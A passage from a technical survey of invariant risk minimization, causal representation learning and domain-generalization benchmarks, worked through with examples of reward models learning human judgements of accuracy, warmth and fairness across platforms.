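In this model, the number of environments that Arjovsky and colleagues require is close to the true minimum, although they called it pessimistic. For 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, their formula gives 25 environments against 21 here, and Rosenfeld and colleagues show that with fewer than 21, a wrong answer scores better than the right one. Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested the threshold with 3 invariant and 6 spurious features. The invariant features gave 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones gave 99.8% until the test reversed their signs. With up to six environments, IRM usually did no better than ordinary training and failed just as badly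 under the reversal. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor, but training was unstable and often collapsed to the ordinary solution until the researchers carefully tuned λ and the learning rate.

This condition is hard to check for a reward model because nobody knows d_e. A conversation's length, tone, formatting, dialect, topic and many other features might correlate with approval on one platform but not another, so a developer with a dozen platforms can't tell whether a dozen is enough.

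One proposed repair limits how much information the representation may keep about the input. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) mentions this *information bottleneck* among the additions to IRM and credits it to Ahuja and others (2021). The limit should help if the invariant features already contain everything the input reveals about the judgement, because the spurious features then add nothing. That assumption fails in the example above, where accuracy mispredicts 16% of judgements and warmth and emoji help with most of those. The sum of warmth and emoji is a single number, like accuracy, so a limit on information gives no reason to prefer accuracy.

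### A predictor that is invariant only where there are data

For non-linear representations, such as those of neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that counting environments no longer helps. Their Theorem 6.1 constructs a predictor in three steps:

1. Around the mean of the spurious features in each training environment, and around its mirror image for the opposite label, draw a ball large enough to hold nearly all the examples from that environment.
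2. For an example inside any of the balls, pass on only the invariant features.
3. For an example outside all the balls, pass on every feature, and weight them as ordinary training would.

The radius of each ball is σ_e times the square root of ε·d_e, where ε is a number above 1. The share of training examples that fall outside the balls is then at most

exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

With 100 spurious features and ε = 2, the bound is e^−12.5, or about 4 in a million. A dataset of 100,000 conversations would probably contain no example on which this predictor differs from the optimal invariant one. Its IRMv1 penalty is also tiny because it shrinks with the square of that share. With only 20 spurious features and the same ε, the bound is 8%, so the construction is a threat mainly when there are many spurious features.

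The balls cover almost all of the training data and almost none of the data from a distant environment. In an example with ten training environments and spurious features that all have variance 1, the balls have a radius of 14. If the mean in a new environment is at least 44 units from every training mean and its mirror image, the theorem's formula implies that the predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained one on at least 99.95% of the new examples. If the spurious features there also point strongly enough to the wrong label, the predictor gets more than 97% of the new examples wrong. The 97% figure assumes that the ordinarily trained predictor worked reasonably well in each training environment, as is usual when people worry about spurious features.

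The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training must find it. A network would have to learn something equivalent to the balls, and the proof does not address how gradient descent behaves. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the objective will often favor the false predictor when d_e is large, since it has lower risk on the exceptional examples and almost no penalty. They conclude that IRM fundamentally does not improve on ordinary training in this setting, which is a stronger claim than an existence proof can support. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so that a representation can memorize them.

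The predictor's existence still defeats the guarantee, because a developer who has driven the IRMv1 objective almost to its minimum cannot infer that the result is invariant beyond the region the data cover. As with functions f and g, a property holds on the training data and fails elsewhere, but here the property is invariance rather than accuracy. Collecting environments that cover the range of possible ones would rule the predictor out, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do just as well in that case.

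### Rules that pass IRMv1's test without being invariant

Kamath and colleagues found a fault in IRMv1 that can arise even with few features and enough environments. Their example has only two features, which can again be accuracy (x₁) and warmth (x₂). Each feature and the judgement y is either +1 or −1. Accuracy agrees with the judgement in 90% of conversations on every platform. Warmth agrees with it in 80% on platform 1 and 75% on platform 2.

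Consider rules of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with squared error. Let a be the average of x₁y, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and let b be the average of x₂y, which is 0.6 on platform 1 and 0.5 on platform 2. IRMv1's slope on a platform is zero when

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂

Only b differs between the platforms, so subtracting one platform's equation from the other's leaves

2a·w₁w₂ = w₂

This holds if w₂ = 0, in which case w₁ must be 0 (the constant rule) or 0.8 (the invariant rule). If w₂ is not zero, w₁ must be 1/(2a) = 0.625, and the original condition then gives w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)), or ±0.331. These two additional rules also have a penalty of exactly zero, and both use warmth. Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied this derivation after the first version of the paper had found the numbers by computer.

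The table compares three rules by half their mean squared error. The last column is for a platform where warmth disagrees with the judgement 90% of the time.

| Rule | Weight on accuracy | Weight on warmth | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Warmth misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited λ | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

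Here IRMv1 makes the result worse. As λ rises from zero, the weight on warmth rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and the error on the misleading platform also increases.

IRMv1 fails because its slope measures only whether multiplying *all* the scores by one number would reduce the error. The false rule gives every accurate reply with a warm response a score of 0.96. The average judgement of such conversations is 0.95 on platform 1, 0.93 on platform 2 and 0 on the misleading platform, so the rule is not invariant. But its errors on different kinds of conversation happen to cancel when the only correction allowed is a common multiplier. The full version of IRM would reject this representation because it lets the final rule correct each score separately.

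Adding more platforms doesn't help, because setting w₁ to 1/(2a) cancels the terms containing b, so the false rule has zero slope however reliable warmth is. Even with infinitely many platforms, IRMv1 would still select the false rule as long as warmth disagreed with the judgement in less than about 28% of training conversations on average.

The example has limits. All three rules make the same yes-or-no predictions, because accuracy always outweighs warmth, so the false rules get only the size of the scores wrong. They also exist only if the invariant feature disagrees with the label less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). The figure is 25% in the original Colored MNIST experiment, so there were no such false rules for IRMv1 to learn there. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the table's noise levels, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary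 training, although the theory predicts that it would do worse. A network that handled shape and color separately came closer to the predicted failure.

Huh and Baidya trace the fault to the fact that IRMv1 checks each environment against its own optimum and never compares environments directly. They propose a reciprocal condition, which they call MRI. IRM asks that the average judgement be the same in every environment for a given score. MRI asks that the average *score* be the same in every environment for a given judgement. Its practical form, MRI-v1, requires only that the average of score times judgement be equal across environments. In the binary example this means

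0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0.8w₁ + 0.5w₂

which forces w₂ to be zero. The false rules disappear, and the best remaining rule is the invariant one.

Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features in linear problems, without assuming normal noise or yes-or-no labels. The theorem still requires more environments than spurious features. It also assumes that judgements have the same distribution in every environment, and that the invariant features are related to them in the same way. This is demanding for human ratings, because the assumption fails if one platform has better replies and therefore more favorable judgements.

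In the earlier regression example, with variances of 10 and 20, the average of accuracy times judgement is 10 on one platform and 20 on the other, so MRI-v1's constraint excludes the accuracy-only rule. The average of warmth times judgement also doubles, from 20 to 40. A linear rule satisfies the constraint only if its scores are uncorrelated with the judgement, and the best such rule is a constant. So when platforms differ in this way, MRI-v1 discards accuracy, the feature that IRM was designed to keep.

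### What if one could solve IRM exactly?

The full IRM problem avoids the false rules of the binary example, but Kamath and colleagues show that it can still lead to a poor rule. Another of their examples has two features, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average judgement given either feature alone is 0.3 times that feature. A rule based on either feature alone is therefore invariant, but no invariant rule uses both.

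The first feature is evenly spread over its three values in every environment, while the spread of the second varies between environments. If the second feature is rarely 0 on the training platforms, it predicts the judgement better there than the first does, and IRM selects it. In other environments in the family, the second feature is almost always 0, and a rule that uses it does no better than a constant prediction. This can happen even though the feature's relation to the judgement is the same in every environment, because IRM's constraint covers only that relation and not how often the feature is informative.

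Even if only one invariant rule is worth having, IRM can find it only if the training environments show which relations are stable across all environments. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments are enough for the full IRM constraint to identify every invariant predictor, provided that there are finitely many possible inputs and that the probabilities in an environment are an *analytic* function of its settings. An analytic function's behavior on any small region determines its behavior everywhere.

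Continuity alone is not enough for the guarantee. In their counterexample, a feature's reliability stays at 90% over the first quarter of the range of environments and changes afterwards. A developer who sampled only that quarter, however densely, would wrongly conclude that the feature is stable. The positive result therefore replaces the need for many environments with an assumption that no such change occurs outside the sampled range. This result applies to full IRM. For IRMv1's weaker constraint, the proof needs a continuous range of training environments.

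Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, go further and prove that an exact solution of the IRM problem minimizes worst-case risk. They allow any continuous representation, so their result covers the kind of function a neural network computes. They use the same set of environments as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, namely every distribution that preserves the judgement's relation to some fixed group of features. For squared error, the theorem has four conditions:

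1. Every relation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
2. Between them, the training environments cover every possible value of the invariant features.
3. The representation has at least as many dimensions as there are invariant features.
4. The distribution of the judgement changes continuously with the invariant features.

A developer can meet condition 3 by choosing a large enough representation, and condition 4 is mild. Condition 2 is a form of overlap, and it fails if deployment involves replies better than any in the training data. The theorem depends mainly on condition 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear result is about how hard that condition is to meet, but Toyota and Fukumizu assume it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet found what would ensure it in their general setting, and they leave aside whether methods such as IRMv1 solve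 the IRM problem.

The theorem is compatible with the negative results because the predictor with the balls is only approximately invariant on the training data, whereas Toyota and Fukumizu require exact invariance. They prove that IRM has the right target, provided the training environments rule out every predictor that is invariant across them but not in new environments.

### Finite data and flexible networks

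Exact invariance also can't be achieved with real samples. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which accuracy disagrees with the judgement 25% of the time and warmth disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With these exact rates, both IRM and its version with a common multiplier find the invariant rule. They then changed the rates slightly, as sampling would, to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% for accuracy and 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2% for warmth. The only rule that then satisfied the multiplier version's constraint in all three environments was to predict zero for everything.

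A sample of 7,500 conversations typically gives an error of half a percentage point in a rate of 25%. IRMv1 tolerates such errors when λ is moderate, because it only penalizes violations of the constraint. As λ grows, its solution jumps to the zero rule. This is a problem for the developer, because the earlier regression example needed a λ far above 10,000 to get rid of warmth. In theory, λ can grow with the sample size, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. In their rerun of the original Colored MNIST experiment, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training across random settings, but the setting that looked best on the training environments did notably worse on the test than predicting zero.

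Large networks have the opposite problem, because they can satisfy the penalty too easily. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if a model's total training risk is at most δ, its squared slope in every training environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how fast the slope can change with the multiplier w. If L = 1, a network with a total risk of 0.001 has a squared slope of at most 0.002, whichever features it uses. When the training environments are similar and spurious features predict almost perfectly in all of them, a network can therefore rely on those features and incur almost no penalty.

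Their remedy is to simulate environments more extreme than the real ones. They first replace IRMv1's penalty with the average squared slope of individual examples, which they can extrapolate because it depends linearly on the distribution of the data. With two environments, for instance, a developer might count the one with the larger penalty twice and subtract the other once, to simulate a third platform further along the same line. This supplies the missing diversity by assuming that new environments differ from the training ones in the same direction as the training ones differ from each other, so it adds nothing where the training environments agree.

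Yoshida and Slavakis report that the method consistently beat other IRM variants in simulations and on four image datasets. But the new penalty can be large even for a perfectly invariant rule, because the slope of a single example is nonzero whenever the judgement contains noise. In the regression example with variances of 10 and 20, the average squared slopes for the accuracy-only rule are 400 and 1,600. For the pooled rule, which relies on warmth, they are about 73 and 148 if the noise is normal. The pooled rule also has the lower training error, so it scores better on the new objective at every λ, with or without extrapolation. Good results on images, where labels are mostly clear, may not carry over to human judgements, which are often noisy.

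### When does a spurious rule do harm?

None of these results implies that a model that uses spurious features will fail in a particular new environment. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyzes this for ordinary training with a small penalty on large weights. The model has two binary features, one invariant and one spurious. Let γ be the invariant feature's correlation with the label, and let ρ be the spurious feature's correlation with the label, which varies between environments.

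If the invariant feature is perfectly reliable, ordinary training gives the spurious feature some weight, but always less than the invariant one, so the classifier makes no errors in any environment, even one where the spurious feature has reversed. If the invariant feature is noisy, the classifier follows the spurious feature instead when the average ρ in training exceeds γ. Whether it then does worse than the invariant rule depends on ρ in the new environment.

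In Li's numerical example, γ is 0.55 and ρ averages 0.80 in training, so the invariant feature is right 77.5% of the time and the spurious one 90%. The trained classifier follows the spurious feature. With the same training data, it is wrong 65% of the time in a new environment where ρ is −0.30, but only 15% of the time in one where ρ is 0.70 and the invariant rule would be wrong 22.5% of the time.

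Li's theorem thus offers a guarantee that requires no search for invariant features. Ordinary training does at least as well as the invariant rule wherever the spurious feature remains at least as reliable as the invariant one. The theorem assumes a limit on how far the spurious correlation can weaken, rather than invariance. A developer would have to justify that limit from knowledge of the new environment, because the training data do not contain it.

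## Can the hidden causes of a judgement be recovered from raw data?

ICP needs a table of measured variables, such as accuracy, warmth and fairness, but a real conversation is raw text, and nobody has measured these qualities in it. IRM accepts raw text but can learn the wrong features. *Causal representation learning* first tries to recover the hidden variables behind the text, so that a developer can then ask which of them cause the judgement.

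Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that hidden features of a text determine its reward. If every combination of those features can appear in the data, and the people who rate one kind of text do not differ systematically from those who rate another, a developer can predict the preference for an unrated text from the average preference among texts with the same hidden features. To do this, the developer needs a function that computes the features from the text, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume only that such a function exists.

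### Recovery up to order and scale

Most work in this field starts from a set of hidden variables z₁, …, zₙ, called *latents*, and an unknown *mixing function* g that turns them into the observed data, x = g(z). If x is a chatbot's reply, the latents might include its accuracy and kindness, and g would be the process that turns them into words. The learner sees only x. The theorems below assume that g is invertible, so no two combinations of latents produce the same x.

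The latents are *identifiable up to permutation and rescaling* if every model that meets the assumptions and reproduces the data's distribution has the same latents, except for their order and scales. Kindness might be the first latent in one model, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the third in another, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that even data from interventions cannot remove these ambiguities.

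Not knowing the order of the variables is harmless, though someone still has to look at examples to find out which one is kindness. Not knowing their scale can matter more, because the definition allows a change of scale to be any smooth one-to-one curve. A judgement that rises in a straight line with true accuracy may therefore follow an unknown curve when plotted against the recovered version of accuracy. A developer could fit that curve where there are data but would not know how to extend it to replies better than those in the data.

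### Two pairs of variables, one set of data

Suppose accuracy *a* and kindness *k* are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new variables:

u = (a + k) / √2

v = (a − k) / √2

Both u and v have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly normal. The pair u and v therefore has the same joint distribution as a and k. Since a = (u + v)/√2 and k = (u − v)/√2, any process that writes text from a and k can be rewritten as one that writes the same texts, with the same frequencies, from u and v. Nobody can tell which pair is real, even from unlimited text. The new pair is the old one rotated by 45 degrees. Any other angle would work too, so there are infinitely many such pairs.

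The two descriptions differ once something changes. If replies on a new platform are kinder by 1 and no more accurate, only k changes in the description that uses k and a, rising by 1. In the other description, both variables change, with u rising by 0.71 and v falling by 0.71.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem extends beyond normal distributions to any two or more independent variables that have a probability density. For every such z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet almost everywhere each component of f(z) depends on every component of z. One such function converts each variable to a normal one, rotates the resulting vector, and converts back. A method given only x therefore cannot determine whether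 it has found z or a thorough mixture of its components.

A method could still succeed if it happened to favor the kind of solution that is true of the data. Locatello and colleagues looked for this by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods that aim to give each factor its own coordinate. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without access to the true factors.

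There is further ambiguity when latents influence one another. If kindness equals accuracy plus some noise, then accuracy and the noise explain the text just as well as accuracy and kindness do, and neither causes the other. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that this alternative is always available when there is only one environment.

### Holding one variable fixed

Interventions can break the tie. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, prove a result that needs one extra dataset for each latent the developer wants to recover. They assume that:

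1. The mixing function is a polynomial of finite degree, and each observation contains enough numbers to make it invertible.
2. The latents fill a solid region, so none of them is completely determined by the others.
3. In the extra dataset, one latent has the same value throughout, while the others still vary in every direction.

The learner trains an *autoencoder*, which consists of an encoder that turns each observation into a few numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the observation from them. The decoder must be a polynomial of the same degree as the mixing function, and one of the encoder's outputs must be constant on the extra dataset. The theorem states that this output equals e·zᵢ + b, where zᵢ is the fixed latent and e and b are constants. The developer doesn't need to know which latent was fixed or at what value, and the latents may depend on one another in any way. The output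 differs from the latent only by an unknown shift and scale, so a rule that is linear in the latent is also linear in the output.

The first half of the proof shows that each output is a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant. For example, with one latent z and polynomials of degree two, perfect reconstruction requires both the output and its square to be polynomials of degree at most two in z. If the output contained z², its square would contain z⁴, so the output must be a straight-line function of z.

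The second half uses the extra dataset, where the chosen output and zᵢ are constant while the other latents vary freely. A nonzero weight on any of those other latents would make the output vary, so all their weights must be zero. In the rotation example, a dataset in which every reply is equally kind excludes u, because u still varies with accuracy.

The polynomial assumption requires each observation to contain many numbers. With degree three, the minimum is 286 for ten latents and 23,426 for fifty, though sparse polynomials need fewer. If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, fixing a latent at one value is not enough. The developer then needs many datasets that fix the same latent at different values, and recovers it only approximately.

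### Comparing pairs of environments

von Kügelgen and colleagues allow any smooth invertible mixing function, as long as it is the same in all environments and the developer knows the number of latents. Their environments come in pairs. Within a pair, two different interventions act on the same latent, and each cuts that latent off from its own causes, which makes it a *perfect* intervention. Every latent needs at least one pair. The developer must know which environments belong together but not which latent they target. The theorem also excludes causal effects that exactly cancel out. It then recovers all the latents, and the causal links between them, up to permutation and rescaling.

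The idea of the proof is to compare how common each text is in the two environments of a pair. The mixing function is the same in both, and so are the equations of all the latents but one, so everything else cancels from the ratio. For example, suppose that two platforms differ only in how fair the described outcomes are, and that fairness is normal with variance 1 and mean 0 on one platform and mean 1 on the other. The ratio is then

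(frequency on platform 2) / (frequency on platform 1) = e^(fairness − ½)

The logarithm of this ratio is fairness minus a half. A developer can estimate the ratio without knowing anything about fairness, for instance by training a classifier to guess which platform a text came from. More generally, the theorem assumes that the ratio always rises or always falls with the targeted latent, so the ratio determines that latent up to a change of scale.

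With two latents, one ordinary environment and one perfect intervention on each latent are enough to recover them, barring an exact coincidence between the distributions. Most of the proof rules out solutions that assign the interventions to the wrong latents. This step is unnecessary if the developer knows which latent each intervention targets. Imperfect interventions are not enough in this setting, because changes that affect only a latent's noise do not rule out a description in which neither latent causes the other.

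The theorem also assumes a strong form of overlap, in which every combination of latent values has positive probability in every environment. The result therefore shows how to separate the latent variables in combinations that the data already contain, but doesn't guarantee anything about combinations that never occur.

### Messier environments, labels and edits

Real platforms rarely differ in one respect only. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, allow interventions that change several latents at once, leave them partly dependent on their causes, and have unknown targets. In exchange, they assume that each latent is a smooth function of its causes plus normal noise, and that these functions are not all linear. They also need many environments, at least

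3n + 3E + T − 2S + 1

Here n is the number of latents, and S is the number of latents that affect no others. E is the number of links in a network that joins each latent to its causes and joins any two causes of the same latent, and T is the number of triangles in that network. Ten latents in a chain, each affecting only the next, require 56 environments, while von Kügelgen and colleagues need 20 perfect interventions. If each of the ten affects all the later ones, they require more than 250 environments. Even with that many environments, a recovered latent may still be mixed with some of its own causes.

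*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) states in an overview of the field that changes across environments can identify the latent variables if the model restricts what may change. No theorem of this kind works for environments that differ in arbitrary ways.

Another source of information is an auxiliary label for each observation, such as its date or topic. iVAE, a method that Ahuja and colleagues list among earlier results, requires such labels and assumes that the latents are independent among observations with the same label. For chatbot replies, this would mean that within one topic, a reply's accuracy doesn't help predict its kindness. That seems doubtful, since a careless writer may fall short on both.

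Before-and-after pairs are often easier to get for text, because anyone can edit a sentence. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) work with a language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They assume that activations are a linear function of the concepts in the text. For each pair of texts, their method explains the difference between the two sets of activations using as few concept changes as possible.

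This preference for few changes lets the method choose between rotated descriptions, because an edit that only makes a reply kinder changes one number in the true description but two in the rotated one. Each edit may change several concepts, and nobody has to record which. But for every concept, the edits that leave it unchanged must together change all the others. If every edit that makes a reply fairer also makes it more polite, the method cannot separate fairness from politeness.

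### Tests on a real system

Researchers often measure recovery with the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). They match each recovered variable with a true one and average the absolute correlations, so a perfect match scores 1. Recovered variables can get a middling score even when each one still mixes the true variables together. The 45-degree rotation above scores 0.71, although each of its variables is an equal mixture of accuracy and kindness.

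Methods recover hidden causes well on data built to suit them. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) reports a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of about 0.95 on simulated time series, where iVAE scored 0.23 and 0.37. Its test on real data measured forecasting rather than recovery of the causes. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) recovers known factors from a controlled image benchmark with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.95.

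A representation can contain information about the hidden factors without separating them, though. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) tested a common training method on another synthetic benchmark. The method scored high on information (R² of 0.92 and 0.94) but much lower on separation (MCC of 0.36 and 0.62).

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests three methods on a physical device, a box with a colored light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizing filters in between. The five latents are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set these themselves, so they knew the right answers, and they chose the settings to match each method's assumptions about the latents.

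One method, which needs an intervention on each latent, scored an MCC of 0.285 on 10,000 photographs from each of six environments. It scored 0.891 on images that a simple noise-free simulator produced from the same settings, which suggests that small fluctuations in the light and the camera were enough to make it fail on the photographs. A second method, which compares the photographs with other sensor readings, recovered the colors but not the filter angles, although a sensor measured each angle almost directly. The third, which uses sequences of images and is told which latent changed at each step, failed on both the real and the simulated data. The photographs did contain enough information to recover all five latents, because an ordinary network trained on the right answers did so.

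Gamella and colleagues can't rule out that the second and third methods failed because of poor training or too little data. The result is still discouraging for text. Writers aiming for the same accuracy and kindness can word a reply in many ways, so text is surely noisier than camera images of a lamp, unless the latents include every choice of words.

### Tests on language models

Joshi and colleagues tested their method on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. The table compares the method's MCC with those of GemmaScope and a *linear probe*. GemmaScope is an existing tool that is also for finding concepts in activations, but it has no identifiability guarantee. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labels for the concept.

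| Texts | Joshi and colleagues | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| single words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| single words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| refusal of requests | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The second row is the most encouraging, because separating correlated concepts is what the theory guarantees. The method found a direction for "English to French" from words about occupations, and that direction also worked on words for household objects. Comparable methods without the guarantee did no better there than simple baselines. But on the concepts in the table closest to human values, the method's advantage over GemmaScope is only about 0.02 for truthfulness and 0.01 for refusal, and the gap for refusal is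 well within the reported variation. The probe is far ahead on sycophancy and refusal.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses such methods and treats it as an open practical question whether the assumptions behind identifiability hold once a model is deployed.

### Changing only the fairness of an outcome

For a learned value function, each theorem requires somebody to change one cause of people's judgements, or hold it constant, while leaving the others free to vary. This may not be possible with fairness. Suppose two people share $100 and one of them gets $60. An equal split would be fairer, but it would also cost that person $10, and people may care about that too.

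*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts *causally separable* if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. The fairness of a split and the amounts people receive are not causally separable. If a model's latents include the amounts and the equality of the split, the amounts determine the equality. The latents then don't fill a solid region, so Ahuja and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. The developer could drop equality from the latents, but would then have to learn how people's judgements depend on the amounts, which the theorem doesn't address. Fairness of procedure is easier to isolate, because the same $60 could go to the winner of a coin toss or to the organizer's brother.

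Even if an isolated change is possible, the data may not show whether it happened. Suppose fairness and length are independent and normal with variance 1. In one pair of platforms, the second has outcomes fairer by 1 and texts longer by 1. In another pair, the second has outcomes fairer by 1 and texts shorter by 1. A developer who believes that each pair differs in a single respect will recover "fairness plus length" and "fairness minus length". These satisfy every assumption of von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem, because the first pair changes only the sum and the second changes only the difference. A developer who names the sum "fairness" and rewards it will reward extra length as much as extra fairness.

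So the claim that only one thing changed has to come from outside the data. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) makes the related general point that identifiability does not imply interventional validity, so a uniquely determined model may still be wrong about what real actions do.

A language model could make the edits, but it may also change things it was not told to change. *RATE* (2024), which measures how single attributes affect reward models, finds that rewrites meant to alter one attribute also alter others, such as grammar or tone, and that these side effects are hard to spot by reading. It detects them by having the language model reverse the rewrite and checking whether the rewards return to their original values. This check misses side effects that don't affect the reward or that the second rewrite happens to undo.

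The number of interventions needed depends on how much the developer wants to recover. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem requires two interventions on every latent, including topic, dialect and anything else that varies in the text, whether or not it affects the judgement. A developer who wants to recover only fairness, and accepts the polynomial assumption, needs just one dataset in which fairness is constant. Ahuja and colleagues note that such a dataset can come from selection instead of intervention, for example by picking out all the images with the same background color. Raters could similarly pick out outcomes they consider equally fair.

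But raters who can do that can also label outcomes as more or less fair, and a developer can train a probe directly on those labels. Causal representation learning is therefore most useful for causes that nobody has thought to label. Nobody can certify that an environment changed one of these causes alone, so the developer would have to rely on results like Ng and colleagues' and collect dozens or hundreds of suitably varied environments. A probe doesn't need these environments, but it is an ordinary learned function, so it may have learned politeness if the labelled texts always described fair outcomes politely.

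## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training on real shifts?

Every guarantee so far depends on assumptions that a developer cannot check from the training data. Researchers can still test whether invariance methods predict better than ordinary training on data from new environments. In these tests, which have mostly used photographs and records about people, such as census and hospital data, the methods have rarely predicted better.

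### DomainBed

Before 2020, researchers usually tested their own new methods with networks, data and settings they had chosen themselves. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite for comparing methods under equal conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both helped invent IRM, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

DomainBed contains seven image datasets, each divided into *domains*, this field's usual word for environments. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain, trained on the others, measured accuracy on the hidden one, and repeated this for each domain. They chose the settings for each of the nine methods from 20 random candidates. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900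 networks in total.

Someone has to pick the best of the 20 settings without seeing the hidden domain, and the table shows how much this choice matters. Each cell gives the accuracy (%) of ordinary training, then of IRM.

| Data used to pick the settings | Colored MNIST | Average of all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0, 51.8 | 67.0, 66.0 |
| each training domain left out in turn | 34.2, 36.3 | 63.8, 62.9 |
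| examples from the hidden domain | 58.5, 70.2 | 68.9, 69.2 |

The last row uses examples from the hidden domain for tuning, which a developer would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it only to show what the methods could do with ideal tuning. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three procedures. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it averages 1.8 points below ordinary training, even with ideal tuning.

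The Colored MNIST figures average over all three choices of hidden environment, so they aren't comparable with the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for the hardest one. They do show that IRM can work, but also that the developer can't tell when it has. In the two original training environments, color predicts the label better than shape does, so choosing the settings that score best on held-out examples from those environments rules out the settings under which IRM ignores color.

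Ordinary training succeeded partly because people already knew which image features should not matter. On the real images, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained every method on randomly cropped, flipped, recolored and grayed copies. They describe this as a way to remove features, because a network that sees the same dog in many colors learns to ignore color. They also suspect that a larger network and careful tuning helped, and they don't rule out that another method could do better with similar improvements.

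Later comparisons mostly gave the same result. DomainBed grew to 14 methods, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from DomainBed's results that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent testing. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts, including datasets of satellite images and microscope images of tissue. The same paper reports that even methods that excel on artificial tasks lose substantial accuracy on WILDS.

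*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026) compares methods with the main part of the network frozen, so that only the training objective differs. IRM and ordinary training both score 62.2% on PACS and stay within half a point of each other on two other DomainBed datasets. The paper claims average gains of roughly two to four points for its own causal method. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also claims favorable DomainBed results for a method based on a causal model of images. These claims need independent tests, because similar gains shrank when DomainBed's creators tuned the competing methods equally well.

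*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) lists SWAD and MIRO among the strongest methods on DomainBed, though neither is designed to identify causes. SWAD looks for solutions whose error barely changes when the network's weights change a little, and MIRO keeps the network's features close to those of a pretrained model.

Ordinary training's record also has a weakness. *Domain-Aware Pruning* cites work by Mayilvahanan and others (2025), who found that large pretrained models often do well on such tests because their training data already contained similar images. For example, cartoons are not a new domain for a network that saw thousands of them in pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) likewise lists the use of pretrained weights as one of DomainBed's defects.

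### Choosing the causes by hand

IRM might do badly simply because it fails to find the causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by choosing the causes by hand. They used 16 prediction tasks based on tables of data about people. The columns had names, such as age and education, so they could consult medical and social research to identify the causes.

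They sorted the columns for each task into nested sets. A feature counts as *causal* if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. The *arguably causal* set adds features that plausibly affect the outcome, including those that the outcome may affect in turn. The last set contains everything. When the task is to predict who has diabetes, education and former smoking are causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure is in neither set, because diabetes raises the risk of it. The domains in this task are racial groups. Other tasks had much longer lists of features:

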